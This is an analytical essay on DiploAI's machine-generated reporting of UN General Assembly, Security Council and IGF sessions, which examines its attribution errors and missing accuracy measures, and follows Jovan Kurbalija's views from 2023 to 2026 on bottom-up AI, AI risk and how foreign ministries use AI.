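Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) gives a long list of points, with the countries that made each one in brackets. South Korea proposed an international organisation for digital ethics, Spain offered to host an AI agency, and the Holy See wanted a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons while states negotiated a treaty. A small mission looking for allies can use this list much more quickly than a week of video.

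According to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023), 94 speakers mentioned digital subjects and 39 speeches covered AI, a sharp rise from 2022 that Diplo attributed mainly to ChatGPT. Digital technology still made up only 2.51% of all the words. Machines are well suited to this sort of counting, since a person who listened to a week of speeches could tell that AI came up often but couldn't give exact figures.

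The list loses the most detail where it groups many countries together. One entry lists sixteen countries, from Britain to Zambia, as supporting new forms of global cooperation on AI, such as ethical norms, regulations and common rules. That group could include both a government that wants a binding treaty and one that wants a voluntary code. Readers see only the finished list, so they can't tell how many of the machine's points the experts corrected, which would have been the most useful result of the trial.

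### Kyoto in October

At the IGF, Diplo set out to report on every session. Its delegation had three or four people, and the team in Belgrade started work before dawn because of the time difference. Kurbalija expected each report to appear on a website and a phone app 20 or 30 minutes after the session ended. He called this walking the talk. He thought there had been enough general discussion of AI ethics and that people would learn how useful or dangerous the technology was only by using it.

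DiploAI's report on Kurbalija's own session in Kyoto attributed some remarks to the wrong speakers. The Security Council debate had mostly avoided this problem because the Council's president announces each speaker by name. In Kyoto, people in the audience walked up to a microphone, and some gave only a first name. Kurbalija told a Brazilian activist that with good AI analysis, two delegates could have the impact of an organisation of 200, but the report on Digital Watch attributed the claim that small groups can have a large impact to the audience. A man from Kenya who works on accessibility for disabled people worried that AI trained on "perfect" data would fail people who make errors. The report listed this concern under the audience and then, in another form, under Kurbalija.

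These mistakes harmed nobody, and the gist of the session is still clear. In a report on a negotiation, the same mistake would mislead a government about which delegation had made an offer.

### Showing the sources of an answer

Kurbalija did not claim the reports were reliable. His remedy, which he called a first step, was to have the system show the source of every answer. Nobody can easily explain how a neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, arrives at a sentence, but its makers can at least show which texts it used. He demonstrated this with an answer about a Security Council session that came mainly from the speech of a professor at King's College, and another that drew on Malta's speech. He suspected that the big companies avoided showing their sources because these would include copyrighted books.

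This remedy works well against unsupported answers. If a model invents a speech by Malta, there is no passage to show. If it adds its own claim to a real speech, a reader who opens the passage will not find that claim.

Linking to sources is a much weaker safeguard when the source is real but the summary is wrong. In the 2024 report on the AI debate, for example, one answer has Mozambique proposing to negotiate a treaty if an existential risk from AI emerges. In another answer, and in the report on Mozambique's speech, it proposes a treaty without that condition. A link to the speech would look equally convincing beside all three, but a ministry that missed the "if" would count Mozambique as a supporter when it had only described an emergency measure. In the same report's overview, the United States and France say that AI can strengthen the global security architecture, improve decisions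 and help humanitarian work. The section on Brazil makes the same three points in nearly the same words, so the overview has probably credited the wrong countries.

A link also proves little if it leads to the machine-generated transcript. Someone who asked what Guterres wanted the new UN body to do could receive an answer about climate change, click on the source and find the invented sentence there. Quotation marks don't guarantee accuracy either. Digital Watch's *Unlocking UN Security Council meetings with AI* quotes Germany's representative as mentioning the "Economic and Security Council", which does not exist; the UN has an Economic and Social Council. Readers can catch such errors only by checking the video or the official record, as Diplo and Switzerland advise.

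Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. If retrieval misses a relevant speech, the answer will have correct sources for everything in it and no sign that a country is missing. A diplomat could guard against this by asking for a list of all speakers, including those who did not mention the subject.

In a post that September, Diplo also considered whether AI "hallucinations" about UN speeches could give diplomats unexpected ideas. Kurbalija said in Kyoto that people had criticised him for wanting to let AI hallucinate. Using AI this way is compatible with using it to report on debates, as long as the two uses are kept separate. An invented compromise may be worth discussing at a brainstorming session, but it would be false in a record of what Slovakia said.

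### The Swiss project and the missing error rate

The reporting work continued on a larger scale in 2024. Switzerland, then an elected member of the Security Council, worked with Diplo to process ten Council meetings held between January 2023 and October 2024. It did so because the Council had met for about 600 hours in 2023, and official records can take several weeks to appear and come as long PDF files. All ten meetings dealt in some way with Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace*, a 2023 policy brief on preventing conflict.

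DiploAI had by then reported on several hundred international meetings, but most were about technology. Peace and security were fairly new to it, so Diplo trained it on the brief and on the official transcripts of about 20 Council meetings. Experts on the Council helped identify more than 400 topics and gave about ten rounds of feedback on the question-and-answer part. Each of the ten meetings got a transcript, a knowledge graph, answers to set questions, and reports by speaker and by theme, and a chatbot covered all ten meetings.

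On 21 and 24 October 2024, Diplo reported live on two of the meetings, one about scientific developments and one about women, peace and security. Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council* lists 583 speeches by 185 speakers across the ten meetings, with a total of 396,172 words. It gives the total length as 201,221 minutes, which is nearly 140 days, but the correct unit is seconds, which makes it just under 56 hours.

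Diplo and Switzerland both warned of errors, and Switzerland called the work experimental, but neither gave an error rate in its accounts of these trials. The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of words a machine gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If a speech has 1,000 words and the machine gets 20 wrong, drops 10 and inserts 10, the rate is 4%. The official records would have allowed a rough calculation, although UN editors tidy up speeches a little.

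Even a low word error rate would be little evidence that the reports are suitable for diplomatic use. The measure counts "anger" for "hunger" as one error and a missing "the" as another, regardless of how much each changes the meaning. Even a missing "the" can matter, and lawyers have argued about one in Resolution 242 since 1967. A better test would be to have people check a few hundred statements from the summaries against the record, and do the same with reports by junior diplomats. The comparison matters because people simplify too. Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways*, a Digital Watch article apparently written by Diplo's staff, described this as a ban on using AI in "automated weapons of war", which is much broader.

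There is just as little evidence about readers. Diplo reported on every session of the IGF again in 2024, when up to ten ran at the same time. According to the IGF's (2024) transcript of a presentation there, Teleanu asked how many people in the room had seen the daily reports and counted three.

The United Nations now has its own public tool, still in preview, that transcribes the original audio and the official interpretation of public meetings. The UN warns users that names may be misheard and tells them not to cite the transcripts as authoritative. Since these transcripts are free, a small mission has less need of Diplo to find out what was said in a debate. It might still want Diplo's summaries and answers, though nobody has measured their accuracy.

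## From October 2023 to 2026: how his view developed

In Kyoto in October 2023, Kurbalija divided ChatGPT's first year into four seasons. The first was a winter of excitement, when people discovered that a program could write a blog post or a master's thesis. Then came a spring of metaphors, when they pictured AI as a danger to society or a helper, followed by a summer of reflections and an autumn of clarity. The IGF captions garble part of the passage, but the names of the seasons are clear.

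Kurbalija had spent the summer considering what Socrates could teach people about questioning a chatbot, how zero travelled from India to Fibonacci, and what Africa's ubuntu tradition, in which a person exists through others, could add to European ideas about knowledge. The autumn of clarity was mostly a hope, because the season had hardly begun and governments were still arguing about what to regulate.

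### The case for bottom-up AI

Kurbalija argued that when he and Teleanu comment on a text, their notes are knowledge that belongs to them, and he saw no reason to pass it to OpenAI or Google. They could keep it or share it with whomever they liked. He recalled how Google and Facebook had turned people's data into a commodity ten years earlier, and thought the same was starting "on much higher level with knowledge". In a January 2026 webinar, which Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026) transcribes, he called data "just ingredients" and said that an automatic summary of a video call also captures the participants' insights.

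Whether users give their knowledge away depends partly on the contract. In 2023 OpenAI could train on conversations in the ordinary version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out, but by default it did not train on what businesses sent through its paid programming interface. In both cases the text leaves the ministry's own systems, and the ministry has to trust the company and the laws of the company's country, which is reason enough not to send a confidential cable. The argument is weaker for published work. Diplo shares much of its work under open licences, so companies can collect it without anyone typing it into a chatbot.

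The next step in the argument is that small, well-annotated collections can support useful tools. Diplo's notes can shape an existing model but can't replace one. Its collection is also no longer small. At a 2025 event summarised in Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI*, Diplo gave half a million annotated UN documents as its example of good data. A three-person mission will never annotate that many. Kurbalija answers that diplomats can annotate during ordinary work, as happens in Diplo's courses. But this requires them to write their comments where software can find them, and many of the best comments are spoken in corridors.

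Kurbalija relied on open-source AI for the underlying model. He praised Meta's Llama and the Emirati model Falcon, and joked that he would never have expected Mark Zuckerberg to become one of his heroes. A ministry that runs Llama on its own server keeps control of its papers, but Meta chooses the training data and decides whether to publish another version. Diplo isn't fully independent either. In 2026 Kurbalija estimated that it had close to 500 API connections, which let its software use other services, and called them a huge vulnerability.

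In Kyoto, Teleanu thought that ministries could and should build their own systems. By 2025 Kurbalija was saying that a basic tool takes minutes to set up, but that fitting it into an organisation's work can take a year or more. A participant at the same event wanted an in-house model for sensitive data. It would be cheap and technically easy, but committees and consultants' reports could delay it. A three-person mission would also need somebody to maintain the server, and a neglected server may be less secure than a large company's. It makes more sense for the ministry to run a system that its missions can use.

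Small countries have built useful tools. Croatia's Bilateral Navigator, described in AFSA's *Beyond Borders*, combines dozens of datasets to map relations between 193 countries, or more than 18,500 pairs. But it uses economic, cultural, defence and population indicators, which are much easier to collect than what a country's diplomats remember.

Kurbalija wanted the same for villages and small cultures. When a young Brazilian in Kyoto asked whether anyone was using AI to preserve their knowledge, he said it was technically easy, but there were no initiatives and no interest in supporting any. He was too pessimistic, since Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had already built speech recognition from its community's own recordings and kept control of the data. Its work is a better example of bottom-up AI than anything he showed in Kyoto.

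### The right to be humanly imperfect

Kurbalija thinks people will never beat machines at optimisation and should stop trying. In Kyoto he called for protecting people's room to be lazy, reflect, make art and make mistakes. He had gone to a flea market in Belgrade to look for a new Turing test, because he considers its traders masters of human psychology.

At the next IGF, in December 2024, he said such a right would let people remain natural, disconnect, stay anonymous and have priority over a machine for a job, according to rough captions of the talk in IGF's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024). He also said that human rights specialists looked at him "as if I'm from the other planet", and bet that the IGF would hold a workshop on the subject within five years. The title of his own Kyoto session had already included the phrase.

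Some of this is already law in France, where employees have had a right to disconnect since 2017. Priority over machines would be much harder to legislate, because a government would have to decide which jobs it covers and who pays for the slower work. Kurbalija argued from history that the Greeks developed philosophy and the British invented football and tennis when they had time to be lazy, but he admitted that other people were doing the work. His examples therefore support a fairer distribution of free time more than a right to make mistakes.

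Kurbalija defended letting AI hallucinate by adding "as we sometimes hallucinate", but the comparison fails when someone has to answer for a mistake. A diplomat who misquotes Slovakia can explain the error, apologise and lose a promotion over it, while a model can't. In December 2024 Kurbalija gave a sensible rule that if Diplo's AI insults a visitor to its website, he is responsible as the director. The same rule can reconcile imperfection with reliable reports, because whoever signs a report is responsible for every sentence in it.

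### Present harms and long-term risks

In Kyoto, a Brazilian activist asked about people losing work to chatbots and automation. Kurbalija said governments should discuss this instead of whether AI might kill everyone. He expected lawyers, accountants and many people in the room to be affected, and he feared for a whole generation. He did not think a universal income would be enough, because work also gives people dignity and a way to realise their potential.

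His distrust of arguments about the distant future comes partly from growing up in socialist Yugoslavia. In 2024 he compared long-termism, which gives great weight to humanity's far future, to the communist promise that people who ask no questions now will live in an ideal society in 30 or 40 years. He admitted that he was "caricaturing a bit".

He was also suspicious of the companies, which told the US Congress that their technology was very dangerous but kept investing in it. Teleanu pointed out that OpenAI head Sam Altman and others wanted rules for future AI but not for the systems they were already selling. Kurbalija agreed and showed a diagram of what governments can regulate: hardware, data, algorithms and apps. He thought the companies preferred to talk about their algorithms' capabilities because that was the vaguest subject. Rules on data might force them to reveal their sources,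 and rules on apps would address concrete misuse. He suspected they wanted to stop competitors and keep a monopoly.

People who take the long-term risks seriously have a good reply. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included company heads, but also Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. The comparison with communism doesn't fit them well either. The party asked people to accept hardship now for a promised paradise, whereas supporters of a pause wanted companies to give up some progress to avoid a disaster. Governments also can't wait for proof, because testing institutes and treaties take years to set up and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. That last point is a problem for bottom-up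 AI, which depends on public models.

In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) conceded that the British had not come close to solving every problem, and wrote that delegates were starting to work out how to balance risk management with innovation. Much of that work doesn't require a choice between present and future harms. The same independent testers can check whether a model discriminates against job applicants and whether it helps someone build a weapon. Kurbalija's worry about monopolies is still reasonable, since expensive licences would favour rich companies, but a government can limit the strictest rules to models trained with enormous computing power, so that they wouldn't apply to Diplo.

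He later took the risk of extinction a little more seriously. According to Digital Watch's machine-made report on the January 2024 predictions, he thought that European rules balanced the risks of extinction, immediate harms and the exclusion of some communities. In 2026 he said he did not know whether AI could cause extinction and would keep the possibility "on the radar", as a lower priority than the immediate problems. But he still compared talk of superintelligence to distracting a crying baby. He was more worried that the owners of AI would rule over everyone else. That is a serious danger, but it assumes that the owners can control their systems, which the people he was criticising doubt. He had become more careful about jobs, and said employers often used AI as an excuse for cuts.

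### What Geneva could contribute

In an opinion piece of 30 November 2023, Kurbalija asked whether Geneva could help reconcile technology and ethics. Jefford (2023), summarising the piece in *Daily Brief*, wrote that AI's advances were a reminder of the part the city could play in resolving conflicts in a digitally connected world. It is natural for a former diplomat to recommend compromise, and Geneva has long experience of hosting it. But compromise requires parties with something to gain, and OpenAI did not need Geneva's agreement to release its next model.

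Six weeks later, at the webinar on the 2024 predictions, Richard Werly worried that Geneva was falling behind Britain and France. Kurbalija thought the city could still lead but had to adapt faster. By 2026 he was avoiding the big AI summits, where he kept hearing the same speeches about ethics and bias. His proposals for Geneva had also become more specific. He suggested that international organisations there could verify information, since people now came to Diplo's website to check what a chatbot had told them. They could also train their staff through apprenticeships and work on technical standards.

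Standards are probably the most useful of these. Kurbalija wanted people to be able to move their data and knowledge graphs from one company's AI to another's, which social media platforms had never made easy. A small state could then change suppliers when the price rose, even if it never built its own model.

### Training diplomats and linguists

In a November 2024 post for Diplo, Kurbalija described diplomatic training that kept its traditional core, including languages and negotiation, and added practical work with AI. Diplo gave briefings of 60 to 90 minutes, including one at Bulgaria's diplomatic institute, and taught a course on thinking about the future just before negotiations on the UN's Pact for the Future. It also explained AI on walks through Geneva's botanical garden. Kurbalija wrote that the walks were effective, but gave no measurements.

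The main course is the AI apprenticeship, in which participants build an assistant for their own organisation. They give it instructions, define its tone and values, compare models and assess the answers. They also learn about data labelling and cybersecurity. In 2026 Kurbalija said it takes five minutes to make an AI agent and at least two months to make a good one. Diplomats can learn from this process because the assistant gives fluent answers on the first day, but finding out what is wrong with them takes weeks.

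He illustrates the underlying weakness with flags. A model that has seen the flags of Denmark, Sweden and Norway will predict that a Nordic flag has a cross, but Greenland considered a cross and chose a different design. Noticing such exceptions is often part of a diplomat's job.

Kurbalija made a similar argument about language in 2025. Geneva has more than a thousand translators and interpreters. In the blog post behind Digital Watch's *Linguists find new purpose in the age of AI*, he wrote that AI recognises patterns well but often misses meaning, nuance and culture, and he advised linguists to specialise and work with developers. Pavel Slunkin, a former diplomat, was less optimistic in his December 2025 report for the Belfer Center. He thought that within a few years software could replace staff who translate and interpret, although its work in rarer languages would need closer supervision.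 Slunkin is probably closer to the truth about the number of jobs, because today's models handle most nuances in English and French, and the remaining work can't support a thousand people.

### The end of bureaucratic diplomacy?

Kurbalija's language about the companies became stronger. Digital Watch's *Kurbalija* reports that in a July 2025 interview with the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu, he warned that collective knowledge could be "privatised, commodified, and sold back to us". Six months later he spoke of a risk of "techno-slavery", in which people would lose the right to make choices. The term is an exaggeration as long as a ministry can cancel its subscription, though cancelling gets harder once its archive and routines depend on one supplier.

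In the same interview he said that diplomacy "needs space to breathe" and that broadcasting proceedings can destroy the privacy that compromise requires. This is a reason to be careful with his own reporting system. Transcripts of public debates do little harm, but delegates who expect a searchable record of every informal meeting will stop trying out concessions there.

By December 2024 he had also seen AI make writing too easy. An international organisation had produced a 120-page AI strategy that still contained traces of ChatGPT, and eight or nine speeches at a conference showed the same AI writing patterns. In January 2026 he again complained about a 120-page document, because a diplomat might still have to read it in case page 56 contained something dangerous for the country. He had lost a related argument at Diplo, where he wanted AI to turn Teleanu's slides on the Global Digital Compact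 into a book, but she wrote all 200 pages herself in 47 days.

Even so, in 2026 he predicted "the end of bureaucratic diplomacy", in which AI would write the reports and diplomats would have time to negotiate and persuade again. Three years earlier he had only asked which parts of reporting a machine could do. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) casts doubt on this prediction, arguing that in most bureaucracies the time saved on drafting cables goes into additional reports, though institutions can choose otherwise. A ministry that wants its diplomats out of the office will have to abolish some reports as well as automate others.

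For 2026, he expected AI to become a commodity, and mentioned that Apple had slowed work on its own language model. He also expected small models to run on an organisation's servers and perhaps on phones. Cheap models help small states, but an organisation that stops building its own models has to get them from somebody else.

He was wrong that large models had reached a plateau and that more chips would not produce better answers. Models improved greatly during 2026. He based one of his arguments for small models on his own writing. Over Christmas he had analysed it and found that he used a vocabulary of three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing an issue, so he wondered why he needed a giant system. But a model needs knowledge of the world as well as the ability to imitate his style, and phrasing a question about fisheries law simply doesn't make it easier to answer.

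Kurbalija also played down AI agents, which carry out tasks without waiting for each instruction, because he thought organisations change too slowly for them to spread quickly. That is fair, but agents suit one of his own ideas. Pérez-Hernández writes in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that they can monitor six committees at once and track which delegations changed their wording the day before. In 2023 Kurbalija wanted almost exactly this for small missions that could not attend every meeting.

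### How foreign ministries use AI now

At a Geneva panel in April 2026, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Gürber said that the question was now how diplomats should adopt AI, not whether they should. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI in Diplomacy* (2026) also reports that Claude Bruderlein of Harvard, whose team had surveyed diplomats, found that their use of AI was growing every year and expected a large majority to use it by 2027.

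Much of this is the drafting and summarising that diplomats expected in early 2023. ChatGPT was already better at it than some of them thought. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting that year and compared them with his department's. He found them "close enough to be scary", according to the Belfer Center.

Consular work played little part in Diplo's 2023 debate. Britain's Foreign Office now has a tool that drafts replies to routine emails about lost passports and marriage documents, which officers approve or edit. Ukraine introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, for consular statements in 2024. These are good uses because the same questions keep coming up and an officer can check an answer against known rules in seconds, which nobody can do with an account of a foreign minister's mood.

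Negotiators use AI too. Glas Srpske's *Dmitrijev* (2026) reports that Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's special presidential envoy, said in November 2026 that it helps prepare for international negotiations. Slunkin suggests using it to simulate the other side's reactions before talks, although he expects negotiation to remain the hardest task to hand over entirely. fp21 cites tests in which the Futures Lab at CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave leading models 400 diplomatic crisis scenarios and found a systematic bias towards escalation. A minister who rehearses with such a model could therefore expect a more aggressive opponent than the real one.

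Access to people still matters as much as it did in 2023. The American diplomat Mahvash Siddiqui writes in The Foreign Service Journal that before Brexit, face-to-face conversations revealed a political undercurrent that data alone would not have shown, and that she and her colleagues used what they heard to warn Washington. She also asks, as Kurbalija does, who looks after decades of diplomatic reporting when the AI runs on private companies' infrastructure. The Geneva panel ended with a debate on how independent diplomats should be of those companies.

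Ministries may be losing the people who can check AI's work. fp21 warns that the US State Department's most knowledgeable career officials may also be its most expendable, because their historical knowledge looks easy to copy with AI. A ministry could protect its archive by running a private model on its own server, but it would still need people who know the history well enough to notice the model's mistakes.
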